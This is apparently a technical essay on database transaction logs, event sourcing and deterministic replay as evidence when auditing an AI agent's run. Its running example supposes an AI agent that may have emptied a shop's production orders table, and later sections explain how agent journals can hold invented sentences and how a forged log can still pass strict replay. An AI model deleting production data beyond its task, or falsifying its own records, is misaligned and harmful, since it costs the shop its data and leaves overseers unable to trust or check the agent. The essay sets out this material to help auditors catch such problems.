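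According to PostgreSQL's *WAL Internals*, the server reads a small control file after a crash to find the latest checkpoint. The checkpoint record gives a starting position in the log, and the server repeats changes from there. It compares LSNs as ARIES does, but needs no separate analysis pass to decide where to start.

The comparison works only if the page on disk is intact. PostgreSQL typically writes a page as 16 disk sectors of 512 bytes each, according to the copy of its manual at begriffs open source, and a power failure can leave some sectors new and others old. The blog post *postgres wal* calls such a page "torn" and warns that applying a small change to it could produce garbage.

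PostgreSQL therefore logs the entire page the first time it changes after each checkpoint. During recovery, it copies this image over whatever is on disk, regardless of the LSNs, and applies later records to the result. In the shop's crash, record 4 would have contained all of page C, and recovery would have worked even if the copy on disk had been torn. These full-page images make the log larger, and PostgreSQL (2026) announced new statistics on how much larger when it released version 19 in November.

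PostgreSQL would also have repeated T2's surviving changes, but it would not then have undone them. *Overview* notes that PostgreSQL has no undo log. It doesn't need one because, when somebody changes a row, it adds a new version marked with the transaction's number and keeps the old version. After the crash, the catalogue would contain two versions of the lamp's row, one showing the lamp on sale and one showing it withdrawn. When somebody looked up the lamp, PostgreSQL would find that T2 had not committed and return the on-sale version. The unused version would take up space until a later cleanup removed it.

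### InnoDB's redo log

InnoDB, the component of the MySQL database that stores its tables, keeps a redo log and a separate undo log. The redo log records changes to pages, so that after a crash InnoDB can repeat any that had not reached the data files. As MySQL's *Innodb redo log* describes the two write-ahead rules, InnoDB waits to write a dirty page until the redo log is on disk up to that page's newest change, and a committing transaction waits until the redo log is on disk up to the end of its own records.

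When InnoDB reorganises an index, it may have to alter three pages, and altering only one of them would break the index. InnoDB therefore writes the log records for such an operation as a group, and after a crash it applies either the whole group or none of it.

To save space, some MySQL redo records store a function's code number and parameters instead of the changed bytes. During recovery, MySQL runs the function again and must get the same page. The function therefore must not depend on data outside the page, and developers should not change what it does without a very strong reason.

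After a crash, InnoDB applies the redo log before it accepts any connections. It then accepts connections while rolling back unfinished transactions in the background, according to MySQL's *InnoDB Recovery*. Rolling back a transaction can take three or four times as long as it had been running, and new transactions may conflict with its locks in the meantime. According to MySQL's *Redo Log*, InnoDB discards the oldest redo data as checkpoints advance. Crash recovery no longer needs that data once the changed pages are on disk.

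### What recovery guarantees

If a transaction's commit record reached stable storage before the crash, all its changes are in the database after recovery. Otherwise, database users see none of them. Hidden traces may remain, such as the log records of T2 or the unused row version in PostgreSQL.

Whether a transaction's changes survive a crash depends on its commit record. If the database crashes after writing that record but before sending confirmation, the changes survive even though the program that requested them never received an answer.

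The shop's auditor can therefore learn something that the agent's journal doesn't record. If the production database crashed along with the machine and recovered normally, whatever emptied the orders table had committed, because an unfinished deletion would have had no visible effect after recovery. The auditor still cannot tell whether the agent's call was responsible.

The guarantee depends on the machine stopping when it fails rather than writing wrong data. If faulty software had wrongly logged a stock of 80 mugs before the crash, the redo pass would have repeated the error. The guarantee also depends on stable storage keeping everything it has acknowledged. The MySQL manual states the assumption that data on disk is available after a power failure. Some drives report a write as finished while the data is still in temporary memory, and a power failure may then cause irrecoverable corruption,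 according to PostgreSQL's manual.

Mohan and colleagues designed ARIES to recover from transaction, system and storage media failures, the three kinds that Haerder and Reuter had listed. Its three passes deal with system failures. For disk failures, an administrator can back up the database while it is in use, because the LSN on each copied page shows which changes the page lacks. None of these failures is deliberate, and ARIES applies the log during recovery without checking whether somebody has rewritten it.

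## What a database transaction log does not guarantee

A committed change survives a crash only if its log record reached stable storage. The database cannot inspect the disk directly, so it relies on the operating system to write the record and report whether the write succeeded. That report can be wrong, and even a log that survives in full omits most of what an agent's auditor wants to know.

### Caches, early confirmations and torn writes

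Data passes through the operating system's cache, often a cache on the disk controller, and usually one inside the drive before it reaches the disk. A program calls fsync to move a file's data out of the operating system's cache, and the call should return only when the data is on the disk. According to PostgreSQL's manual, this depends on the hardware. Many consumer drives hold recent writes in memory that loses its contents in a power failure, and many solid-state drives by default ignore the command to flush that memory. The manual makes administrators responsible for checking their equipment.

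If a drive confirms a write that it has only cached, fsync succeeds and the database reports the transaction to its client as committed. According to an overview on the blog eatonphil, databases and file systems generally have no defence against this, or against a drive that writes data to the wrong place.

Some databases also let users give up a little durability for speed. With PostgreSQL's synchronous_commit setting off, the server confirms a commit before the log record is on disk. If other settings are at their defaults, a crash can then erase up to about 0.6 seconds of confirmed transactions. The database stays consistent because recovery applies the same log and stops a little earlier. PostgreSQL's manual suggests the setting for noncritical transactions, and any client can choose it for its own session. A harness could therefore receive a confirmation, accurately record that a deletion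 had committed, and find after a crash that the rows were still there.

Databases cope better with torn writes, which leave a page partly new and partly old. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Full page writes* explains why a single power failure cannot ruin both the page and the full-page image that would repair it. The page rule requires the image to be on disk before PostgreSQL starts writing the page, so if the failure tears the log record, PostgreSQL has not yet started changing the page on disk. MySQL's InnoDB gets the same protection by writing every modified page to a separate file before writing it to its proper place.

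### When fsync fails

An fsync call can also return an error, and for 20 years PostgreSQL incorrectly responded by calling it again. *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* (Rebello, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reports that after a failed write, Linux file systems marked the affected pages as clean, although the disk did not have their contents. The second fsync therefore found nothing to write and reported success, and PostgreSQL then discarded the log records that held the only good copy of the changes.

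To see how common such problems were, Rebello and colleagues made single disk writes fail beneath three Linux file systems, ext4, XFS and Btrfs. All three marked the page clean, and none retried the data write. On ext4 and XFS, programs read the new data from memory until the operating system dropped the page, and then read the old data from disk. Btrfs reverted to the old data at once. When ext4 was set to write data to its own journal first, the fsync call reported success and the next one returned the error.

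They then ran five programs on a simulator that copied these behaviours: the relational databases PostgreSQL and SQLite, and the key-value stores Redis, LMDB and LevelDB. Each program added or updated a single entry while one write failed.

| Program | Response to a failed fsync | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | Ignores the error and reports success | Old, corrupted or missing entries after a restart |
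| LMDB | Cancels the change in memory and reports an error | A "failed" change that takes effect; old or corrupted values |
| LevelDB | Leaves its memory unchanged and reports an error | A "failed" change that takes effect; old, corrupted or missing entries |
| SQLite | Reverts its memory and reports an error | A "failed" change that takes effect; corrupted or missing entries |
| PostgreSQL | Crashes on purpose and recovers from its log | A "failed" change that takes effect; old values or the loss of an existing row |

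LMDB, LevelDB and PostgreSQL showed the old, corrupted and missing data only when the simulator copied ext4's data-journaling mode. Because of the delayed error, PostgreSQL could finish a checkpoint and discard log records it still needed.

The "failed" changes matter more to an auditor. Suppose PostgreSQL writes the commit record for a deletion, the fsync fails, and the client gets an error. When PostgreSQL restarts, it reads its log from the memory of the operating system, which kept running. The commit record is intact there, so recovery applies the deletion. If the client was a harness, its journal now lists the deletion as failed even though it took place.

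None of the five strategies worked in every case. After a failed fsync, a program cannot tell whether the disk has all, some or none of the data. Rebello and colleagues thought PostgreSQL's option of writing its log directly to the drive, bypassing the operating system's cache, might be the best available. That option avoided the false failures but did not prevent the losses with ext4's data journaling.

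A post on the OpenLDAP mailing list, where LMDB's developers discuss their work, rejects the test that produced LMDB's false failures. The simulator assumed that the drive wrote the one sector LMDB needed but failed on another sector of the same page. The post argues that a sector with a hard write error would usually be unreadable too, so a later read would fail instead of returning the cancelled change. It adds that modern drives write each 4 KB block either completely or not at all, so a page could not be partly written. It accepts that the results for ext4's data journaling are disturbing and advises LMDB users to turn that mode off.

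The objection is convincing for permanent faults on drives with 4 KB sectors. But the study simulated temporary faults, after which a sector may be readable again, and eatonphil warns against assuming any particular sector size. The objection also does not apply to the false failures in LevelDB and PostgreSQL, because those came from reading an intact log record in memory and did not require a half-written page.

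Some of the problems already had fixes when the study appeared, and others have received them since. Munro (2018), in *PANIC on fsync() failure*, made PostgreSQL crash deliberately when fsync() fails, because the log may hold the only remaining copy of the data. PostgreSQL also added this change to older versions, back to 9.4, and Linux 4.13 improved its error handling (Postgres Weekly, *Fsync Errors*).

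The study also found that an ext4 option meant to stop the file system after a failed data write had no effect, which Rebello (2020) reported in *Bug 207729*. Li (2025) proposed a repair in *ext4*, which would help only administrators who turn the option on. When another developer offered a further patch in June 2026, Zhang (2026) replied in *ext4, jbd2* that the reported problem looked outdated. Linux still drops unwritten pages after a failure, according to The Build's *All Your GUCs in a Row*, and PostgreSQL still crashes by default in response.

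### Lost and torn writes in seven systems

Programs can also lose data when fsync works, if they call it too late or not at all. *When Amnesia Strikes* (Ramos, Azevedo and colleagues, 2024) presents LazyFS, a test file system that keeps writes in memory until a program calls fsync. On command, LazyFS discards all the waiting data or saves only chosen pieces of it, to simulate a power failure.

They used it on PostgreSQL, Redis, LevelDB, PebblesDB (a relative of LevelDB), the cluster-coordination systems etcd and ZooKeeper, and software for the Lightning Network, a payment system. They reproduced 20 bugs. Users had already reported twelve of these, five with instructions for reproducing them and seven in vaguer terms. The other eight were new, and developers confirmed four of them. Eight of the twelve older bugs still occurred in more recent versions. The researchers chose the bug reports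 as examples, so the counts do not indicate how often such failures happen.

Nine of the twelve older reports concerned log files or metadata files. For instance, ZooKeeper could not restart if the power failed after it had created a new transaction log but before the file's header was on disk. Redis could lose a newly added user without giving an error if the power failed, even after a normal shutdown, because it never forced the file containing the user to disk.

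Large writes caused problems because an operating system may save their parts in any order. When etcd first starts, it writes 16 KiB in one call, and it could not restart if only half of that survived a crash. Its developers suggested four smaller writes with an fsync after each, but when Ramos and colleagues tried this, a crash after the first write still left a file that etcd rejected. A harness that stores the model's full input may write far larger records. Unless it guards against this, a crash could preserve the end of a record and lose the beginning.

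Error messages and repair tools can also mislead investigators. A recent version of ZooKeeper reported a missing snapshot file when the file was present and the transaction log was damaged. LevelDB's repair function joined the surviving pieces of a torn record into a single wrong entry. Investigators should copy the files before trying to repair them.

### How recovery finds the end of a log

A database that crashes cannot mark where its log ends. Recovery therefore reads forward from the checkpoint and stops at the first record that fails its checks. PostgreSQL checks each record's length, the position it stores for the previous record, and its CRC-32C checksum. The position check is necessary because PostgreSQL reuses old log files, so older records with correct checksums may remain past the true end of the log.

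This method works well when the crash damaged only the last record. But recovery can stop early for other reasons, as the log of the mug purchase shows. In that log, record 6 committed the customer's transaction, T1, and record 7 was the last to survive.

| What happened to the log | Where recovery stops | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The crash left record 8 half-written | After record 7 | None; record 8 belonged to an unfinished transaction |
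| A failing disk later garbled record 6 | After record 5 | T1 appears unfinished, and the customer's confirmed purchase disappears |
| Somebody overwrote everything from record 6 onwards with zeros | After record 5 | The same |

If a disk fault corrupts record 6, recovery never reaches record 7, even though record 7 is intact. Whatever made recovery stop, PostgreSQL starts normally and writes new records from that point, overwriting any that followed. Redis may prompt the user to run a checking tool that cuts the log back to the last good entry before the damage, removing undamaged later entries too. Both responses are sensible ways to get a database running again, but they can destroy evidence of why the log ended there.

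The data files sometimes show that records are missing from the end of the log. Because of the page rule, a page on disk should never have a higher sequence number than the last record in the log. In the mug example, page A was on disk with number 5. If someone had cut the log after record 4, an investigator who examined the page before the restart could tell that a record was missing. A cut that removed the latest checkpoint record would normally prevent PostgreSQL from starting. But removing only records 6 and 7 would leave no such clue, because no page on disk contained their changes.

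### Alteration, reuse and omission

A CRC-32C checksum would miss only about one in four billion cases of random damage, but like any checksum it does not stop a forger. An administrator could make a deletion appear an hour earlier than it happened by changing the time in the commit record and recomputing the checksum. Except in the few databases with a built-in hash chain, the later records would need no changes, because each refers to the previous record by position, not content.

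PostgreSQL would probably never detect an altered log record once a checkpoint has made that record unnecessary for recovery. The server doesn't need to check the record again unless it is still sending the log to another server. For the same reason, it doesn't keep the log for long. The log is stored in files of normally 16 MB each, and the server reuses old files by renaming them, as PostgreSQL's manual describes. In a busy database this can happen within minutes.

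A renamed log file keeps its old contents until the server overwrites them, so an investigator who copies the log directory quickly may find old records under a new name. An archive set up before the incident would also hold them. The shop in the running example has less time to copy the files because it has already restarted its machine, and PostgreSQL makes a checkpoint after crash recovery and can then reuse earlier files.

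Anyone who controls the operating-system account that runs the database can edit or delete the log files. PostgreSQL includes a tool, pg_resetwal, that discards the log so that a badly damaged server can start. An administrator can also keep a table's changes out of the log by declaring the table unlogged, which makes writing faster. PostgreSQL automatically empties unlogged tables after a crash, so the shop's auditor should check whether the orders table was unlogged. If it was, the crash alone could explain why it is empty.

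Because the transaction log exists for recovery, it also omits information that the database doesn't need to rebuild its tables. Databases generally don't log reads, so an agent could copy every customer's address before deleting an order, and the log would show only the deletion. Nor would the log record a command that the database refused for lack of permission. The prompt, the approval and the reason for a command never enter the log either, and the database usually never receives them.

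### The shop's deletion in PostgreSQL's log

Suppose that the shop's databases run on PostgreSQL, the orders table is an ordinary logged table, and someone saved the log files in time. PostgreSQL includes a program, pg_waldump, that prints log records in readable form. For a table with only three orders, the relevant part might contain the following, with invented numbers:

| Position in bytes | Transaction | Record |
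|---|---|---|
| 5000 | 8812 | Delete: database 16384, table 16421, page 0, row 1 |
| 5056 | 8812 | Delete: database 16384, table 16421, page 0, row 2 |
| 5112 | 8812 | Delete: database 16384, table 16421, page 0, row 3 |
| 5168 | 8812 | Commit: 14:03:07 |

The auditor can look up the numbers in these records in PostgreSQL's system tables and learn whether the deletion reached the production database or the test database, which the agent's journal left open. If the two databases are on the same server, they share one log, and the auditor can tell them apart by the database number. If they are on separate servers, each has its own log. PostgreSQL writes one record for each deleted row, so the auditor can count the lost orders. The commit record gives the time of the commit by the server's clock.

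The log does not record the database account, the program that sent the command, the machine it came from or the command's text. An employee or a faulty nightly cleanup job could have left identical records. If the harness had timestamped "call sent" and the time was 14:03:06, the auditor would have good reason to suspect the agent. A matching time would still be only circumstantial evidence, particularly where several programs use the database.

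The contents of the deleted orders are harder to find. By default, PostgreSQL's delete record gives a row's position but not its data. The record can hold more if the shop uses logical replication, which sends row changes to another database. AWS explains that PostgreSQL then normally logs a deleted row's key columns, such as the order number, and that setting REPLICA IDENTITY to FULL makes it log every column. In an example from Pigsty's *PostgreSQL Replica Identity Explained*, the decoded log of a deletion under FULL shows the whole row, a name and a number. Under NOTHING, the log shows that a deletion happened but includes none of the row's data.

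The setting has no effect unless logical replication is in use, according to the manual section that Paquier and Wang reorganised. The standard logging level, which begriffs open source's *Write Ahead Log* gives as "replica", does not enable logical replication by itself. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) say that from version 19 an administrator can enable it at that level without restarting the server. Enabling it after the incident would help only with later deletions.

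The orders may have survived by accident, though. A command that deletes every order changes every page that holds one, so the log may contain full-page images of most of those pages, including the deleted orders. The table's file also keeps deleted rows until the next cleanup, which PostgreSQL may start automatically within minutes of a large deletion. Anyone who hopes to recover the orders should stop the server and copy its files immediately.

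### MySQL's binary log and pgAudit

MySQL keeps a binary log in addition to InnoDB's redo log. It is mainly used to copy changes to other servers and to bring a restored backup forward to a chosen moment. Under the current defaults, it records every column of each deleted row, and the server keeps the files for 30 days. If the shop had used MySQL, the auditor could probably have read the lost orders in the binary log, and the staff could have restored them.

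The binary log is little better than PostgreSQL's log as evidence of who did what. It does not record reads, and its entry for a deletion normally does not name the account. A user with sufficient privileges can switch off binary logging for a single session, delete the orders and switch it back on, and the binary log will not record the deletion. InnoDB's redo log would still contain the page changes, but only until the server reused the space.

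pgAudit, an extension for PostgreSQL, is designed for auditing. An administrator has to install it and choose what it should record. It then writes the type of each command, the table and the command's text to the server's ordinary message log, and it can include reads. With suitable settings, each line also gives the account, the database and the client's address. For the shop, such a line could identify the account that sent the deletion. If the agent used the same account as the staff, the auditor would still have to find out which of them was responsible.

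A pgAudit entry does not prove that a command had a lasting effect. If the database later rolls back the transaction, the entry stays in the message log. A committed change can also lack an entry, because PostgreSQL does not force the message log to disk before confirming a commit. When the shop's machine stopped, it could have lost the pgAudit entry for a deletion that the write-ahead log records as committed. The auditor would do best with both logs, using the message log to identify the account and the command, and the write-ahead log to identify the committed changes. An administrator with access to the server's files could edit either log.

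### An auditor's questions

The table assumes PostgreSQL with default settings. Except in the last two rows, it also assumes that the relevant log files still exist and nobody has altered them.

| Question | Transaction log | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did a deletion commit? | Answered | The log has a commit record for the transaction |
| Which database and table did it affect? | Answered | Each delete record identifies both by number |
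| How many orders did it remove? | Answered | There is one delete record per row |
| When did it happen? | Answered | The commit record has a time from the server's clock |
| What did the deleted orders contain? | Partly answered | Page images may include them, but the delete records do not |
| Did the agent do anything afterwards? | Partly answered | Later changes to the database appear, but without the name of whoever made them |
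| Which account or agent sent the command? | Not answered | The log identifies only the transaction |
| What did the agent read? | Not answered | PostgreSQL does not log reads for recovery |
| What was the agent's task, and who approved the deletion? | Not answered | The database does not need this information for recovery |
| Does the log still have all its records? | Partly answered | A missing file or an impossible page number can reveal a gap, but a cut near the end can look like a crash |
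| Has anyone changed a record? | Not answered | Checksums reveal accidental damage, but a forger can recompute them |

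## Event sourcing and the replay of an agent's run

PostgreSQL can reuse its log files within minutes because the shop's data is in the tables, and the log only has to protect them. An application that uses event sourcing instead keeps its log permanently and computes the tables from it, so its staff can delete and rebuild the tables. Several harnesses published in 2026 apply this design to AI agents, partly because it would let an auditor recompute the state of a run at any earlier moment.

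### State as a function of events

An event-sourced application, as Fowler described it in *Event Sourcing* (2005), captures every change to its state as an event. It stores the events in the order in which it applied them and keeps them for as long as the state itself. Each state follows from the one before it and the next event:

state(n) = f(state(n−1), event(n))

Here f is the application's own rule for applying an event. Verraes (2014), in *A Functional Foundation for CQRS/ES*, writes the whole computation as a left fold, a standard programming operation that starts from an initial value and applies one function to each item of a list in turn. Suppose the shop tracked its stock this way, starting with eight mugs:

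| n | Event | Mugs in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting state | 8 |
| 1 | A customer orders three mugs (order 503) | 5 |
| 2 | The customer cancels order 503 | 8 |
| 3 | An employee finds a broken mug | 7 |

A transaction log for the same afternoon might contain only the changes 8 → 5, 5 → 8 and 8 → 7. The database could rebuild the same count from it, but a reader could not tell the cancellation from a delivery of three mugs. arc42's *event sourcing*, a page in a reference work on software quality, likewise notes that tools that turn a database's changes into a stream of events supply the row changes without the intent behind them.

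Nobody edits an event after it is recorded. If order 503 had really been for two mugs, an employee would add an event that puts one mug back, much as a bookkeeper adds a correcting entry. Fowler also describes replacing a mistaken event and recomputing everything after it. In an audit trail, the mistaken event would have to stay, because somebody may have acted on it.

All of this depends on every change starting as an event, but an agent with a direct connection to the database can change data without creating one. If the shop's agent had emptied an orders table computed from events, the staff could have rebuilt the table. They could also have worked out from the events that the orders should still be there and that something must have bypassed the application, but not what it was.

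For an auditor, the main advantage of an event log over an ordinary log is that the application depends on its events. If a cancellation is missing from the event log, the order stays open and somebody ships the mugs, whereas nobody may notice the same gap in an ordinary log until an investigation. A missing record of a read or a refused command would still go unnoticed, because neither affects the state. arc42 considers a plain audit log cheaper where nobody computes state from the history, and Fowler concedes that ordinary logging can also show support staff what a customer did.

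### Snapshots and changed code

Replaying years of events is slow, so applications save snapshots of the computed state. Fowler gives the example of a system that starts each day from an overnight snapshot and, after a crash, replays only the events since then. An application can discard a snapshot and recompute it as long as it still has the earlier events, but without those events an auditor can't check that the snapshot is correct.

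*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a harness that one operator ran for 23 days. The harness computes its state from ten append-only files. It limits the replay by age, by default loading only the last 30 days of several files at startup. It also merges similar entries in the agent's memory and drops old failures in which it has little confidence. Brady states that normal operation never changes or deletes a record in the files, so an investigator should read those rather than rely on what the agent can recall.

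Changing the program causes a subtler problem because it also changes f. Suppose a bug had put back twice as many mugs as a customer cancelled, so that the program showed 11 mugs in stock after event 2. A replay after the bug was fixed would give 8, the right number for a stocktake. But an investigator who wants to know why an agent did not reorder mugs needs the 11 that the agent saw, and getting it requires the old version of the program. Even the new program has to keep some old rules, such as Fowler's example of a charge that was $10 before 18 November and $15 afterwards.

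Event formats change too. A later version of the shop's program might expect every cancellation to name the person who made it, but event 2 has no such field. Programmers can rewrite the old events or translate them each time the program reads them. Translation is better for an audit trail because it keeps the original record, and an outsider may be unable to tell rewriting from tampering.

### ActiveGraph

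Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, applies event sourcing to an agent's entire run. The paper's open-source harness, ActiveGraph, stores the user's goal, the model's responses and the tools' results as events in one log. It computes a graph from these events, made up of objects, such as companies and claims, and the relations between them. Small programs called behaviours react to changes in the graph. A behaviour may call the model or a tool, and it adds its results to the log as new events, which can trigger other behaviours.

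Most events carry a pointer to the event that caused them. The example run, an investment check on three sample companies, begins like this:

| Event | Content | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness loads a package of behaviours, version 0.1.0 | None |
| 2 | The user sets a goal: investigate Northwind Robotics | None |
| 3 | A planning behaviour starts | Event 2 |
| 4 | The planning behaviour creates an entry for the company | Event 2 |
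| 5 | The planning behaviour finishes | Event 2 |
| 7 | A question-writing behaviour sends a request to the model | Event 4 |

An investigator can follow these pointers back from a sentence in the final report to the request that produced it. Each event also has a time and an actor, but the actor of event 2 is just "user", so the shop's auditor could not tell from a log in the same format which employee set the task.

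Event 7 contains a hash of the whole request, which covers the instructions, the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. ActiveGraph stores the model's response under that hash. If a behaviour sends a request with the same hash during a replay, it gets the stored response and the harness does not call the model. Fowler had proposed a similar approach for exchange rates. An application that processes an event on 5 December and replays it on 20 December needs the earlier rate, so it has to store the rate when it first receives it.

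For tools, ActiveGraph builds the key from the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. This key is ambiguous when an agent makes the same call twice and the result changes in between. If the shop's agent had counted the production orders before and after the deletion, both calls would have had the same key but different results, so a faithful replay must also follow the sequence of the calls. Fowler's sketch largely avoids this problem by searching only the queries the application made while processing the same event.

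Recorded responses are not enough to reproduce a run if a behaviour itself acts unpredictably. Nakajima therefore forbids behaviours from reading the clock, generating random numbers or contacting the outside world except through the harness. They also must not depend on shared data that changes between runs. Nothing checks these rules when a programmer writes a behaviour, and violations are detected only during replay, in only one of the two modes.

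ActiveGraph loads a run in permissive mode by default. It applies the recorded events and reuses stored model responses where the hashes match. If a hash doesn't match, for example because someone has edited a prompt, it calls the model again and adds the new response to the new run. In strict mode, it reruns the behaviours, compares each event they produce with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference. A behaviour that reads the clock fails only in strict mode. Strict mode is better for an audit, because permissive mode can respond to a discrepancy by calling the model again.

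ActiveGraph can also branch a run. It copies the events up to a chosen point, applies a change and continues live from there. In a 200-step run with a change at step 150, the user pays for no new model calls in the first 149 steps. The shop's investigator could branch just before the agent opened a misleading settings file, remove the file and see whether the agent still proposed the same deletion. The tools would have to work on copies of the databases, because tool calls in a branch make real changes. Since each branch would show only one of the model's possible responses, the investigator would need many branches with the file and many without it to estimate how much the file mattered.

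The example run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Nakajima ran it twice and got identical logs. Both runs used pre-recorded model and tool responses, so the result shows that the harness is deterministic but does not test a live agent. Nakajima does not claim better task performance and lists several gaps. ActiveGraph has no snapshots, so it would have to replay a million-event run in full, and Nakajima leaves open how several machines could write to one log.

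### ESAA and its two case studies

dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, puts event sourcing between coding agents and a project's files. The agents may not write files. They submit proposed changes in a fixed format, and a conventional program called the orchestrator checks them, writes the files and records the events. From the events it computes a task list, which it stores with a hash. A "verify" command replays the events and compares the hash of the resulting list with the stored one. A finished task stays finished, and a defect found later leads to a new task.

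| | Landing page | Clinical dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 9 of 9 | 31 of 50 |
| Events | 49 | 86 |
| Types of event | 15 | 5 |
| Rejected agent outputs | 0 | 0 |
| Result of "verify" | OK | OK |

The first project was a small website, where a combination of commercial coding tools replaced the orchestrator. The second was a dashboard, on which four agents worked at the same time for about 15 hours. The abstract reports success for both runs, although 19 of the dashboard's tasks were still open.

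The dashboard's log contains 30 completion events, while the paper reports 31 finished tasks. The extra task may have been finished before the log began, but in a design that computes its task list from events, an auditor would want to see the event that closed it.

The larger weakness is that the second log no longer records file writes, which dos Santos Filho thinks a reader can infer from an agent claiming a task and later completing it. An investigator can infer from this that some file probably changed, but not which file or how. In one extract, an agent completes a task 26 seconds after claiming it, and the evidence of success is a field that reads "Rules documented: true".

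"Verify" would not fill this gap because its hash covers the task list, including file names, but not the files' contents. Someone could replace the dashboard's code and still get "OK". The orchestrator also writes the events and the stored hash, so if it were faulty or malicious, it could record false events with a matching hash.

### Running the model again

ActiveGraph's replay doesn't test whether the model would give the recorded response again. To find out, an auditor has to resend the request, and the new response may differ.

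One source of variation between runs is the deliberate random draw of each token (a word or word fragment). A fixed seed for the random-number generator makes the draws repeatable. Setting the temperature to zero removes them, because the server then always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this variation from numerical differences, which a seed does not fix.

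The numerical differences come from rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. A computer that rounds after every step gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced the changing order to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. A graphics processor that repeated one multiplication a thousand times got exactly the same result each time, but the size of a batch can affect how the processor splits up its sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

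Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured the effect by running 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with published weights, first one at a time and then on a server handling six requests a second. The two outputs for a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, they soon had almost nothing in common, because the model bases each new token on the earlier ones. In an agent's run, the difference would grow further, because one changed word in a command can change everything the tools return.

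Thinking Machines Lab's remedy, the batch-invariant method, is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this idea, but they can be slow. When Gond and colleagues sent SGLang eleven requests at once and only one needed a repeatable answer, output for all eleven fell by 56%. Their own system generates text at full speed. For requests that need repeatable answers, such as those for auditing, it then rechecks the text under fixed conditions and redoes the parts that differ. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of the batches and reports 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant method.

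The existing modes are also less repeatable than their names suggest. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference as deterministic if the server produces bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible next token whenever the model, configuration, prompt and random state are the same. They tested four configurations of the existing modes in vLLM and SGLang. Three passed every test on Llama-3.1-8B, but all four failed some tests of every kind on Gemma3-4B. Their own server program, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically that its design meets the definition, under stated assumptions about the hardware and compiler.

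A server generates a response one token at a time, but an auditor can save time by feeding the finished response to the model in one pass and checking the scores. In a test of whether the two methods produce the same scores, one SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons on Llama. With Vosti, all of them matched.

Where the original server was not deterministic, an auditor can still look for differences too large to be caused by rounding. *DiFR* (2025) compares recorded tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, it can detect almost without error that a provider used a lower-precision version of the model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a response is from an ideal calculation without rounding.

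These methods make rerunning a model useful as evidence, but only if the auditor can run the model and the journal contains the full input, the sampling settings and the seed. The company that serves a closed model would have to do the check itself or give someone access. The shop's journal does not even record which model the agent used.

### A reference copy as a judge

Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010) used replay in *Accountable Virtual Machines* to check a machine whose owner might be cheating. They ran software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and logged everything that could make one run differ from another, including incoming network messages and the exact point in the program at which each interrupt occurred. Every outgoing message carried a signed fingerprint of the log so far, which the recipient kept. An auditor first checked the log against these fingerprints,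 then fed the recorded inputs to a trusted copy of the software. If the copy sent different messages, the machine had deviated from it, and the log and signatures could convince a third party of this.

*Accountable Virtual Machines* tested replay as a way to detect 26 cheats for the online game Counterstrike. All 26 had to be installed inside the virtual machine, so replaying the log on an honest copy of the game would diverge from the recorded run. For 22 of the cheats, detection depended on how the programmer had built them. For example, a player could run an aiming program outside the virtual machine and feed its movements in as if they came from a mouse. The replay would then succeed, because the auditor cannot verify inputs from sources other than the network. The other four cheats, such as unlimited ammunition, would be detectable in any form, since no honest copy of the game lets a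 player fire more shots than they have ammunition for. The game ran 13% slower during recording, and the log grew by about 148 MB an hour after compression.

Much of this applies to a harness, which is an ordinary program. An auditor could give a trusted copy the recorded model responses, tool results, approvals and clock readings, and check whether it makes the same calls. A modified harness that skipped the approval step would fail this test. In the shop's case, the replay could also show where a correct harness would have sent the deletion, which the journal does not record. This would work if the harness takes the database address from its settings and the copy has the same version and that day's settings.

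The guarantee is harder to transfer to an agent's run. Haeberlen and colleagues could expose a dishonest machine because the other parties signed their messages and kept the machine's signed hashes of its log. An agent harness exchanges messages with a model provider, several tools and a human. Unless they do the same, the harness can invent a model response or an approval as easily as a game cheat can invent a mouse movement.

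This scheme works poorly for the model itself, because an ordinary server draws one of many acceptable responses. If the reference copy gives a different response, that does not show that anyone cheated. Deterministic inference removes this obstacle for models that an auditor can run. Even then, a matching response would not mean that the model had behaved well. Haeberlen and colleagues note that replay does not reveal a bug in the reference software, because the bug recurs. Similarly, a model that mistook the production address for the test address would repeat the mistake in the replay.

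### A false log that replays

Nakajima calls a successful strict replay proof that a run is reproducible. It does not prove that the run happened as recorded. Suppose the shop's harness had worked like ActiveGraph, and the run had continued until the tool returned "3 orders deleted from production" and the model wrote a summary. Suppose also that an administrator then wanted the journal to show nobody at fault.

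If the administrator changes only "production" to "test" in the tool's result, strict replay exposes the forgery. The next request to the model included that result, so the request's hash no longer matches the recorded one. But the administrator can also edit the recorded request, recompute its hash and correct the model's summary where it mentions production. If the rest of the log is consistent with these edits, every behaviour produces the recorded events and the replay passes, because it compares the log only with results computed from the same log.

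Haeberlen and colleagues note more generally that a machine can record false information so that the replay looks correct. Rerunning the model would make forgery harder, because it could expose an invented sentence like the ones aider added to its journals in the tests by Dai and colleagues. But the forger could change the recorded input until the model produced the desired sentence. To catch a careful forgery, the auditor needs a record that the forger did not control, such as the production database's own log of the deleted rows.

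Strict replay is better at finding honest mistakes. When SWE-agent dropped a rejected reply from its journal, the next request would have included text that was missing from the remaining records. A replay that compared full requests would probably have stopped there, without the second recorder that Dai and colleagues needed. Replay does not help in this way at the end of a log. A trusted copy of the shop's harness would work through the task, the proposed deletion and the approval, send the call and wait for a result. The replay would match all four records whether or not the production database had received the deletion.

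## Recording actions that take effect outside the journal

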